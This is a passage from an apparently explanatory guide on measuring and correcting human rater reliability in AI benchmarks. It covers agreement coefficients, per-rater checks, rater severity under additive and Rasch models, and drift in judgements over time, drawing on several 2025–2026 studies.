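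Alpha and Cohen's kappa give different values when two raters differ in severity. Suppose the first rater passes 90 of 100 answers and the second passes 70. They both pass 68 and both fail 8, so they agree on 76%. Kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.25. Kappa's expected agreement is calculated from each rater's own pass rate, so part of the difference in severity is treated as chance. Alpha uses the pooled pass rate, so all of that difference counts as disagreement.

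### Why a fixed alarm misfires

A monitoring dashboard may recalculate kappa every week and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold such as 0.6. To see what can go wrong, suppose two raters each correctly judge 95% of good answers and 95% of bad answers, and make their mistakes independently. They then agree on 90.5% of answers, whatever the quality of the model.

| Share of answers that are good | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
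|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 90.5% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The alarm goes off soon after the share of good answers reaches 90%. An improvement in the models would therefore lead the organiser to investigate raters whose work has not changed.

An alarm on AC1 can miss a drop in the raters' accuracy. If accuracy fell from 95% to 93% while the share of good answers rose from 50% to 95%, AC1 would rise from 0.81 to 0.84.

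*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) shows both movements in real data, though its raters were four language models reading company filings. A change in the rule about which documents counted brought the two possible verdicts slightly closer to an even split. Kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of models, but by at most 0.016 because the balance of verdicts had changed so little.

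A dashboard is easier to read if it shows percent agreement, the pass rate and agreement on the rarer verdict next to the coefficient. In the example with 94% passes, agreement on fails is one third, which is more informative than either 0.29 or 0.91. The organiser can also keep the mix of good and bad answers in the overlap constant from week to week, so that a change in kappa is more likely to come from the raters. Menzner and Leidner add that an organiser should choose the main statistic in advance, not report the most favourable of several.

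### Where 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 come from

The cut-off of 0.6 comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical research, notes that most studies interpret kappa on this scale, although Landis and Koch described it as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper.

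The cut-off of 0.8 comes from Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis. He had noticed that correlations between coded variables tended not to be significant when the reliability of the hand-coded data was below 0.8. He considered values from 0.67 to 0.8 good enough for tentative conclusions. He was writing about alpha in a particular kind of research, but Carletta urged language researchers to adopt kappa in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), and they came to apply the same rule of thumb to kappa. A cut-off of 0.7 may be Krippendorff's lower limit rounded up, or a rule borrowed from psychological testing, where it applies to the total score on a test.

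Each of these cut-offs can correspond to different levels of rater accuracy. The next table shows how accurate two equally accurate raters must be to reach each cut-off, if their mistakes are independent and equally common on good and bad answers.

| Kappa | Accuracy needed when 50% of answers are good | Accuracy needed when 90% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 89% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 98% |

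A pair of raters who clear the 0.8 bar on mixed answers would barely clear the 0.6 bar on mostly good ones.

The Landis and Koch scale for kappa fits AC1 even less well. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse video, reports 91% agreement on quality checks and an AC1 of 0.879, and uses the scale to describe its results as substantial to near-perfect. Most of its verdicts were "acceptable". When one verdict is common enough, raters who choose at random would also score in the top band, as did the random raters with an AC1 of 0.87.

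Even among trained professionals, agreement often falls below the cut-offs. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports agreement between human translation raters well below 0.667 on scores calculated from marked errors. Such ratings can still be useful when many are combined, as in PainterBench, where 12 ratings were averaged for each question. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many ratings go into each score and how small a difference the benchmark has to detect. The organiser can set it by running a pilot in which raters known to be good score the same mix of answers.

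### From the pool to a single rater

An agreement score for the whole pool of raters doesn't show which of them are responsible for it. A middling score may mean that all the raters are slightly unreliable, or that most are excellent and a few are guessing.

To score one rater, the organiser calculates how often that rater matched the others on the overlap items. The best comparison is how often those others matched one another on the same items, since a rater with hard items will agree less with everybody. If raters in a pool are each right 90% of the time on pass-or-fail items and make independent mistakes, two of them agree 82% of the time. A rater who is right 70% of the time agrees with each of them 66% of the time, and one who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time.

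Recent work matters more than a lifetime average, so the calculation usually covers a rolling window of the latest overlap items. Suppose the normal rate in the pool is 80%, and Ben matched a randomly chosen colleague on 20 of his last 30 overlap items. His rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 49% to 81%. This includes the normal rate, so he may have been unlucky. If he matched on 40 of his last 60, the interval narrows to between 54% and 77%, and the organiser has a reason to look at his work. If 30 of every 200 ratings are overlap items, Ben needs 400 ratings to fill a 60-item window. A longer window would be more precise but would take longer to show that a good rater had become careless.

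Some false alarms are unavoidable. With 95% intervals and 50 sound raters, about one will fall below the normal rate by chance in each window. The organiser can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second low window or using a wider interval.

Percent agreement suits this purpose better than kappa, because kappa is unstable when one verdict is rare. In the example with 90 joint passes, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of roughly −0.07 to 0.65, even with 100 items. With the same eight disagreements, kappa would have been 0.16 if the raters had agreed on one failed answer instead of two, and 0.39 if they had agreed on three.

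Organisers who want a confidence interval for a coefficient can use a bootstrap. A program draws items at random from the overlap set, allowing repeats, to make a sample of the original size. It recalculates the coefficient, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It must draw whole items with all their ratings, because ratings of the same item are not independent. When Almaghout and colleagues tested differences in agreement, they drew whole source passages, each with all its translations, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that a widely used formula for the precision of Fleiss' kappa, built into software such as SPSS, is not valid for confidence intervals.

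Another per-rater measure is the change in the pool's alpha when one person's ratings are left out. Almaghout and colleagues used a related method to test LLM judges, replacing one round of human ratings at a time with a model's and recalculating alpha. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, alpha rises from 0.81 to 1 when Ben's scores are removed, even though he is consistent and scores every answer exactly one point lower than the other two do. A low agreement figure doesn't distinguish erratic raters from strict ones, so it is a poor reason to remove anyone without looking further.

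### Raters who agree and are wrong

Shared taste is only one reason raters can agree on a wrong standard. James adds oversimplified or biased guidelines, and time pressure, which can raise agreement when hurried raters all rely on the same superficial cues. Raters also keep agreeing when their standards decline in the same way at the same time.

Statistics calculated from the ratings alone cannot show whether raters agree because they are right or because they share an error. If all the raters fail an answer, the ratings are identical whether the answer is bad or the raters have all made the same mistake. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* makes this argument and tests it on a Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rate and the most likely true answers from the pattern of agreement. When all four language models answered that a filing did not state a certain threshold,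 the Dawid–Skene model, which had no way to allow for a shared mistake, put the probability that they were wrong below 0.0001.

Shared errors also lower the best raters' scores on the per-rater measure. Suppose a fifth of the answers contain a subtle factual error that one careful rater catches and everyone else misses. The careful rater agrees with the others on at most 80% of items, while the others can agree with one another on all of them, so the dashboard flags the careful rater.

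A whole group of raters can miss many errors, as a study of translation shows. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-examined English–Russian translations from the 2024 WMT contest. They hired 13 professional translators, who passed editing tests and interviews and learned a new marking scheme called RATE. The translators worked without time pressure on 497 passages, each in eight versions, seven by machines and one by a person. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each version, compared with 34 seconds for the original raters, and marked 4.66 errors per version, compared with 0.65. The original error spans covered only 21% of those the professionals found.

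The professionals' spans covered 90% of the original ones, which suggests that they found nearly everything the first raters had found and much more. But this figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because someone who marks seven times as many errors will cover more of another person's marks by chance, and the calculation treats a passage as fully covered if the original raters marked nothing in it.

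Popov and colleagues changed the raters, the time and the marking scheme together, so the 21% can't be put down to skill alone. A comparison group of in-house raters helps to separate the causes. These native Russian speakers with advanced English used essentially the same scheme as the original contest but had to meet stricter requirements, and they took 2.5 minutes per version. They found 3.34 errors per version, about five times as many as the original raters, so the new scheme was not the main reason for the difference. When pairs of these in-house raters judged the same text, their error spans overlapped by 59%, which Popov and colleagues consider reasonably good. Yet the group's spans covered only 52% of the errors that the professionals marked, which an organiser could not have learned from the agreement figure alone.

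Nobody independently checked whether the additional errors were real, and some may be matters of taste. They still affected the ranking. On overall scores, the original ratings of these passages separated the eight versions into only two statistically distinct groups, while the professionals' ratings separated them into seven. An organiser can find out what a pool of raters misses only by using better raters or gold items.

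### Raters who disagree for good reasons

All of these measures count a rater who differs from the others as a possible problem, but on a question such as whether an answer about drug use is harmful, the rater may simply have a different view. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) argue in the AAAI paper *ARTICLE* that removing outliers can silence minorities. They imagine raters from two countries at war being asked which side is winning. If most of the raters come from one country, those from the other will look unreliable and be removed.

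Filtering raters by agreement can remove nearly everyone who holds a minority view, even if they are careful. Suppose 100 equally careful raters judge the safety of a model's answers. Half of the answers give frank advice about drugs, which 80 raters consider safe and 20 consider unsafe. All the raters have the same view of the other answers. Because of occasional slips, any two raters with the same view of an answer agree 90% of the time. A rater from the majority then agrees with the rest of the pool 82% of the time, and one from the minority 58% of the time. If each rater shares enough items with others, removing those who agree with the rest less than 70% of the time excludes nearly all of the minority and almost nobody else. The share of "safe" verdicts on the frank answers rises from 77% to 95%. Average agreement also rises, from 77% to 90%, which makes the quality of the ratings appear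 to have improved.

Real pools do divide along such lines. James cites research that found people in different countries differ widely in which English posts they label as hate speech, and Petrova and colleagues saw model rankings change between age groups. Taking the majority's verdict on each item can lose information even if no rater is removed. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) used language models to check labels on subjective tasks, and the models rejected combined labels more often than individual raters' labels. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the models' judgement, but it fits the idea that a majority verdict can be a mixture of views that no single person holds.

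An organiser who accepts the objection still has to remove people who click at random. Dutta and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency with their own earlier judgements, without using other raters' opinions. Their method gives a language model ten comments with one rater's labels, "offensive" or "non-offensive", and asks it to predict how the same person labelled the rest. The predictions are scored with F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that were right with the share of true labels the model found. If the score falls below a threshold, the method removes the rater as inconsistent.

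The researchers tested the method on two collections of social media comments, not on ratings of model outputs. To measure its success, they had the language model use only the ratings from the remaining raters to predict which comments Democrats, Republicans and independents would find offensive. They compared the results with those of CrowdTruth, an established method that scores raters by their agreement with others.

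| Group | Toxicity Ratings: CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings: consistency method | VOICED: CrowdTruth | VOICED: consistency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Republicans | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Independents | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The consistency method did better in every group, slightly in the first collection and clearly in the second. But the test was biased towards this method. The same language model selected the raters whose labels it could predict and then predicted those raters' labels, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

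The method also removed about 30% of the raters in the first collection and 45% in the second, far more than most organisers could do without. It generally removed the smallest share of Democrats, so the removals were not politically neutral. The language model's leanings may contribute to this, since *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models’ Posteriors* (2025) finds that raters with minority views can align better with language models. A rater whose views the model predicts well will look more consistent than an equally consistent rater whose views it predicts poorly.

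An example from Dutta and colleagues shows how hard it is to recognise inconsistency. A rater labelled one comment offensive and another non-offensive, although both comments opposed government control of abortion. But the first also expressed disapproval of abortion and complained about rioting, while the second insulted the religious right. A rater with firm political views could have consistently labelled them that way. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and that it works less well for people with few ratings.

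A rater's consistency is different from their agreement with other raters. Dutta and colleagues also scored raters with several language models, and for each model classed the lower-scoring half as inconsistent. Any two models produced mostly the same group of inconsistent raters. When raters were instead split in half by their CrowdTruth scores, the lower half's overlap with the language-model groups was close to chance in the first collection and below chance in the second. Removing raters who disagree with the majority is therefore a poor substitute for removing inconsistent ones.

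Repeating items tests consistency more directly and needs no language model. The organiser shows a rater the same item again, after enough other work for the rater to forget the first judgement, and counts how often the two verdicts match. In the drug-advice example, raters from both groups would match their own earlier verdicts 90% of the time, while someone clicking at random would do so only 50% of the time. It is unrealistic to expect perfect repetition, since a rater who departs from their settled view one time in ten gives the same verdict twice only 82% of the time.

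A rater can also be consistent without reading the answers, for example by always choosing the one on the left. When repeating a pairwise choice, the organiser should therefore swap the two answers, a check that Stanford AIMS Lab recommends for LLM judges. A rater who always chooses the left answer will then contradict themselves every time. Repeated items take as much rating time as gold items, and they can't be used to detect a rater who misread the instructions and consistently applies the wrong rule.

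Gold items can catch that mistake if the organiser limits them to clear cases. For a safety benchmark, a suitable item might be an answer with working instructions for making a poison, or an obviously harmless recipe. The experts who approve each item should come from different groups. Both the majority and the minority in the drug-advice example would pass such a test, but easy items can't measure skill on harder questions.

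If the organiser knows the raters' backgrounds, as in most paid pools, it is also worth checking who the flagged raters are before removing anyone. If they come mostly from one country or age group, the more likely explanations are a real difference of opinion or a badly translated instruction. The organiser can then publish results for each group separately, or report how raters split on each item, instead of forcing a single answer.

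## Separating strict raters from weak answers

Ben scored every answer exactly one point below Ana and Chloe. This lowered his pool's agreement, but the organiser can correct his scores by adding a point to each. The correction matters when Ben rates some models more often than others. If Ben scores 70% of model X's answers and 30% of model Y's, and Ana scores the rest, X's average will be 0.4 points below Y's even if the two models are equally good.

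An organiser can balance the assignment of raters within one round, but this is harder over several months because raters leave and others replace them. Suppose Ana rates all of a model's answers in March and gives an average of 4.0. In April Ben joins and rates half of the new batch. Ana's half averages 4.2 and Ben's 3.2, so the batch averages 3.7. The model's score has fallen by 0.3 points, although Ana, the only person who rated in both months, gave higher scores in April.

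### The additive model

The simplest correction treats every score as a sum:

score = quality + severity + noise

Quality is how good the model is in that batch. Severity is a fixed number for each rater, and in this version it is negative for strict raters. Noise is everything else, such as a lapse in attention or an unusually hard prompt.

Ana and Ben rated the same model at the same time in April, so the organiser can measure Ben's severity by comparing their scores. Ben's average was 3.2 and Ana's was 4.2, so Ben scored the model 1.0 lower. Adding 1.0 to each of Ben's scores raises the April average to 4.2, which means the model improved by 0.2. With more raters and batches, the organiser can make all these comparisons at once by fitting a regression with one term for each batch and one for each rater.

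The same model shows how a new rater can look like a change in the thing being rated. Apart from noise, the change in the raw average is

change in quality + sum over raters of (change in the rater's share of the batch × the rater's severity)

Ben's share rose from 0 to 0.5, so the raw change is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.3.

These severities are measured relative to Ana because she rated both batches, so they don't show whether she is too generous or Ben is too harsh.

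### A stricter rater who masked an improvement

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, describes a real case of this kind in a deployed product, not a public benchmark. The product, Zara, is a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and other remote work. Esposito is micro1's chief economist and Zhang is at Harvard University, according to the company's page for *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

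Between March and August 2026, three raters scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They used a rubric with nine categories, including latency, speech pacing and video freezes. The main index is the average of the nine category scores. Zhang and Esposito report it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary between recordings.

Rater A worked on every batch, alone until 21 May. Rater B then joined and scored about half of each batch. A third rater scored only 47 recordings, all in one batch. Within the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and rater together explained 16.2%.

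If B scores half of a batch, the raw average falls by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.40 standard deviations, with no change in the agent. B's strictness hid most of the improvement between 9 May, the last batch before B joined, and 10 August. The raw average rose by only 0.13 over that time, while the adjusted average rose by 0.48, because B scored 43% of the August batch and lowered that batch's raw average by 0.34. Over the whole period, the raw trend was flat, at 0.002 standard deviations per month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102. After Zhang and Esposito also smoothed out the noise in individual batches, the index rose by 0.53 between 29 March and 10 August.

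The improvement also appears without adjusting for severity, as A's own scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations per month. Candidates' complaints also suggest an improvement. Support tickets about interviews increased, but more slowly than tickets about technical issues, so they fell by about 10% per month relative to that category. However, the ticket data begin only in May.

A single severity figure for B would still be misleading, because his strictness depended on what he was judging.

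| Measure | B compared with A |
|---|---|
| Nine-category index | 0.79 standard deviations lower |
| Latency | 1.40 standard deviations lower |
| Conversation structure | 0.13 standard deviations lower |
| Overall impression, from 1 to 10 | 0.09 standard deviations higher, within the margin of error |
| Critical failures flagged | 2.2 percentage points fewer |

B was much stricter about latency, slightly stricter about structure, and more lenient about declaring a critical failure. If the organiser added 0.79 to all his category scores, latency would still look too weak and structure would look too strong, and engineers who used the results to choose what to repair might work on the wrong thing. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend estimating severity separately for each category. They found the largest gaps where raters judged a matter of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and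 almost none where raters recorded an event, such as whether the video froze, so there is less severity to correct when a rubric is based on events.

The study had only two main raters, so it shows how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is. The effect may be much smaller in large, well-trained pools. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, cite research that found few large rater effects among professional scorers of educational tests. They expect rater effects to be a bigger problem in AI evaluation, where pools are often small and temporary, so a few unusual raters can affect the results.

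### When severity can be estimated

The organiser first needs a link between the raters. If Ana had scored all of March and Ben all of April, their averages of 4.0 and 3.2 could mean that Ben is stricter or that the model got worse, and the organiser could not calculate which from the scores.

If raters are arranged in a ring and each shares items with the next, all of them can be compared, but comparisons across a long ring may be too imprecise to use. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of musical taste, arranged 99 raters this way. Each rated four tracks, two in common with the previous rater and two in common with the next. Suppose each rater gives each track a single score, with random error that has a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the estimated difference in severity between two raters on opposite sides of the ring is then about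 five points. If all 99 rated the same four tracks, it would be 0.7, but the study would cover only four tracks. An organiser who wants to compare all the raters with one another needs a design between these extremes.

The organiser also has to assign items without regard to difficulty, unless the raters judge the same items. When two people score the same answer, its difficulty affects both scores and cancels out in the comparison. When they split a batch, a rater who receives the harder half looks strict. At micro1, A and B split each batch, so the estimate of 0.79 depends on neither having received systematically worse interviews. Zhang and Esposito could not check this because they had no data on the candidate, device or network behind each recording.

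The trend in A's own scores doesn't establish whether B was stricter or rated weaker answers. If B had received the harder interviews from May onwards, A would have been left with easier ones, and her average would have risen even if the agent had stayed the same. The category results suggest more strongly that B was stricter. Worse interviews should have produced more freezes and critical failures in B's half, but the two raters agreed about freezes and B flagged fewer critical failures. Assigning interviews at random would have removed the doubt without extra work.

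Even then, the adjusted trend would also reflect any change in who was interviewed. For instance, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. A benchmark that gives every model the same prompts avoids this problem.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model subtracts the same amount from every answer, which can't be right near the ends of a scale. A strict rater may give a mediocre answer 2 instead of 3, but has less room to mark down an answer that everyone considers excellent. Educational testing has long used the many-facet Rasch model, which allows for this. A facet is anything that affects the score, such as the answer, the criterion or the rater. The model predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of k and not the next lower score:

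log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability of a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the score just below it.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the answer.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion, since high marks may be harder to earn for accuracy than for fluency.
- ρ (rho) is the rater's severity. Because the formula subtracts it, a strict rater has a positive value here.
- τₖ (tau) is the threshold for score k, which is high if raters are reluctant to move up to that score.

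The values of θ, δ, ρ and τₖ are in logits, the unit of log-odds. When the right side of the formula equals zero, the two neighbouring scores are equally likely. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. A program finds the values that best fit all the ratings together.

The pass-or-fail version shows how this differs from simple addition. Suppose δ and τ are both zero. An answer of quality 1 passes 73% of the time with a rater of severity 0 and 50% with a rater of severity 1. With the same two raters, an answer of quality 4 passes 98% and 95% of the time. The stricter rater lowers the first answer's pass rate by 23 percentage points and the second's by only 3.

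Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to summaries of news articles that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen raters had scored the work of 19 summarisers from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summarisers included language models trained in several ways, human writers, and a simple rule that copied an article's first three sentences. In this version of the model, each rater has their own thresholds, which can reveal someone who avoids the ends of the scale. Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be strict. Rater 10, one of the strict ones, also kept to the middle of the scale.

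On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Rater 10 had helped score one of these two models, which could explain part of that model's rise.

This new ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model to each summariser separately because they could not estimate a version with the summariser as another facet from the data. Separate fits don't necessarily share a zero point, so a summariser with a higher quality estimate may not be better than one with a lower estimate. Only 371 summaries, about 20 per summariser, had ratings from two or more people, which is not much to link 15 raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

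### Raters who differ in more than severity

The basic Rasch model suits only raters who broadly agree on which answers are better. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025) point out in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* that the model gives two raters the same severity if they pass the same share of the work, even if one passes the best half and the other passes the worst half. More general versions add a number for how well each rater distinguishes good work from bad.

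Adjusting for a rater's severity does not correct careless ratings. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to SummEval ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. Even after the model allowed for severity, individual ratings typically differed from its predictions by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. The resulting quality estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with estimates from seven LLM judges. Using only the three experts raised the correlation with the same judges to 0.69. If the crowd workers had differed from the experts only in severity, removing them should have made little difference.

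Strictness can also reflect a reasonable opinion. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking facts in AI answers to veterinary questions, uses a Rasch model to combine several people's scores for how harmful a claim could be. The raters differed substantially in severity, which here means how sensitive they were to harm: some gave higher scores to less dangerous claims than others did. The model adjusts for these differences to put the raters on a common scale. But if the most cautious rater is the one who understands the danger, the model corrects for that knowledge as if it were a personal habit. An expert has to examine the disputed claims to determine whether the caution is justified.

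### Severity that changes over time

The additive model and the basic Rasch model both give each rater one fixed severity. If all the raters become stricter by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same, so the adjustment wrongly attributes the fall in scores to the LLM under test.

Changes in one rater relative to another are easier to see. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that it was constant. The gap was smallest on 1 June, when B scored half of the batch. If B was only 0.53 below A's usual standard that day, an adjustment based on 0.79 raised the batch average by 0.13 too much, which is as large as the whole raw increase between May and August. The gap showed no trend over time, so the error matters less for a change over several months than for the score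 of a single batch.

Organisers with more data can let each rater's severity vary over time. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) gives each rater a separate severity for each period and links it to the rater's severity in the previous period, reasoning that people's standards usually change gradually. The link lets the program use ratings from neighbouring periods when one period has few.

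*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a more recent extension that accounts for changes within a rating session. A rater's severity can depend on the quality of the item they rated just before, so a decent answer may receive a lower score when it follows a brilliant one. The raters' average ability to tell good from bad can also rise as they warm up and fall as they tire. The paper applies the method to smell tests and to assessments of health-care professionals, not to ratings of language models. The method requires a record of the order in which each rater saw the items. A benchmark organiser can more easily avoid much of the effect of the preceding item by giving each rater a different random order, so that no language model's answers regularly follow those of a strong one.

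### Why pairwise choices are less exposed

In a pairwise choice, the rater's severity cancels out:

(quality of A + severity) − (quality of B + severity) = quality of A − quality of B

Zhang and Esposito rely on the same cancellation when they use A's scores from different batches to follow the agent over time.

Severity can return if raters are allowed to reject both answers. Suppose answer A has a quality of 1 logit and answer B a quality of 0. Two raters each decide separately whether each answer is good enough, and the second rater is 2 logits stricter than the first. The pass-or-fail Rasch model predicts these results:

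| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is good enough | 37% | 24% |
| Only B is good enough | 13% | 9% |
| Both are good enough | 37% | 3% |
| Neither is good enough | 13% | 64% |

When exactly one answer is good enough, the odds that it is A are about 2.7 to 1 for both raters, so a Bradley–Terry rating based only on those cases would be the same with either rater. But the strict rater rejects both answers nearly five times as often as the lenient one. If the organiser counts every case without a winner as half a win for each side, A's win rate is 62% with the lenient rater and 57% with the strict one. Rater severity therefore affects a leaderboard with a "both are bad" button more than one that requires a choice, and the effect depends on how the analyst treats those votes.

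Strictness about one criterion doesn't cancel out in pairwise comparisons. If one answer is faster and the other is better organised, a rater who is strict about delays will choose the faster one more often than a rater who is more lenient about them. In the benchmark, this looks like a difference in taste.

Pairwise choices can also solve the problem of raters changing between evaluations. An organiser who wants to know whether a model has improved can save its old answers and show them beside the new ones in random order. A new rater then judges both versions by the same standard, however strict that rater is.

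## Detecting changes in judgement over time

A severity correction puts raters on a common scale, but it can't show whether that scale has changed over time. Drift can affect one rater or the whole pool.

### Drift in one rater and in the pool

A rater's judgement can change within an hour or over several months. Tired raters skip the slow parts of the task, such as checking a calculation. Habit can have the same effect, since someone who has opened fifty citations and found no errors may stop opening them. A rater may also reinterpret the rubric, for instance by deciding after one difficult case that a "complete" answer must mention exceptions.

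Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for drift within single sessions in a public set of image labels. Each of 2,571 crowd workers had sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat or truck, with ten attention checks mixed in. Eighteen workers were over ten percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered. Nine of the eighteen passed the attention checks, which had a pass mark of 75%. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 95%, the average in this dataset, chance alone would produce about one drop of more than ten points, so most of the eighteen probably did get worse.

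Fewer than 1% of the workers drifted this much, but the task was easy and the sessions short. Experts doing harder work can tire too. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. An organiser can look for the same pattern by comparing accuracy on gold items near the start and end of sessions. This requires combining many sessions, because one session has too few gold items.

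The pool drifts when stricter or more lenient recruits join, or when the existing raters change their standards together. Comparing a recruit's scores with the existing raters' scores on the same items reveals a strict recruit. A change that all the raters share is much harder to detect, because agreement statistics compare raters with one another in the same period. If all the raters lower every score by one point, the differences between them stay the same, and so does that month's alpha. An alpha calculated across the months before and after the drop can even rise, because the drop spreads out the scores and so increases the expected disagreement.

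*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a study of summaries written by LLMs, recalculated alpha after every 20 completed samples and sent raters a recalibration reminder whenever it fell below 0.70. This can detect raters drifting apart, but not drift they all share. The study also duplicated 5% of the samples to measure each rater's consistency. Duplicates can reveal shared drift if enough time passes between the two ratings and the organiser checks both how often the scores match and whether the second tends to be lower.

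Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they could not have detected shared drift in their study of the interviewing agent Zara.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Researchers can use Arena's public vote log to hold the models fixed and check whether the verdicts change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, uses 1,260,967 blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. It includes only votes in which both models were frozen, meaning either a dated version that its vendor described as fixed or a model with published, unchanging weights, which gave 2,231 pairs of models. The study compares each pair only with itself at other dates, so a change in the mix of models could not create a trend.

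The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose between these periods in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the change over the full 7.4 months. Careless voting would have moved the stronger model's share of these votes towards one half. That share was less stable in 2023, when it fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, but those months had few votes and mostly early models.

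The researchers then repeated the calculation on subsets of the votes to see whether something other than the voters could explain the rise.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
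| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Models whose answer length stayed stable | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between interface changes | 1.03 |

Individual voters became harsher over time, so newcomers can't account for all of the rise in harshness. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had formed higher expectations elsewhere. A single encounter with a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. These results fit the idea that people's standards rise slowly as they get used to better AI.

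A change in the prompts is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and length reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and the trend was positive in each of the seven most common languages. But the log doesn't contain the text of the prompts, and the measured features explained only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Voters could have asked harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels missed. The estimate was 1.61 points on prompts that recur often, but there were too few votes to rule out zero.

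A vendor can also change how it serves a fixed model, for example by adding hidden instructions or lowering the limit on answer length. Such changes often alter how much a model writes, so the researchers checked eight models whose answer length had stayed stable. The rise was smaller for these models but still clear. The code for the battle page interface changed 56 times, but the jumps in "both are bad" votes at the eleven major changes were no larger on average than jumps on arbitrary dates.

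The evidence that voters became harder to please is therefore strong, though harder prompts may account for some of the 1.71 points. The researchers can't tell whether voters raised their standards or noticed more flaws. They identified voters by network address, so they may have counted several people in an office as one voter, or one person as several. The study period ended in August 2024, and the models and many of the voters have changed since, so the 1.71-point rate should not be used to correct current votes.

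A stricter pool of raters, like a single strict rater, narrows the stronger model's lead if the organiser counts votes without a winner as half a win for each side. Suppose 64% of votes choose a winner and the stronger model gets two thirds of them, which gives it a lead of about 75 Elo points. If raters become stricter and that 64% falls to 50% because more of them vote "both are bad", the lead falls to about 58 points, assuming the stronger model still gets two thirds of the votes with a winner.

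### Subtracting the shared drift

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested whether other models' votes could be used to correct a model's "both are bad" rate. For each of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, they took these steps:

1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. In the remaining frozen pairs, estimate how far each month's "both are bad" share lies above or below the first month's, comparing each pair only with itself.
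3. Subtract that month's figure from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Calculate the trend that remains in those pairs.

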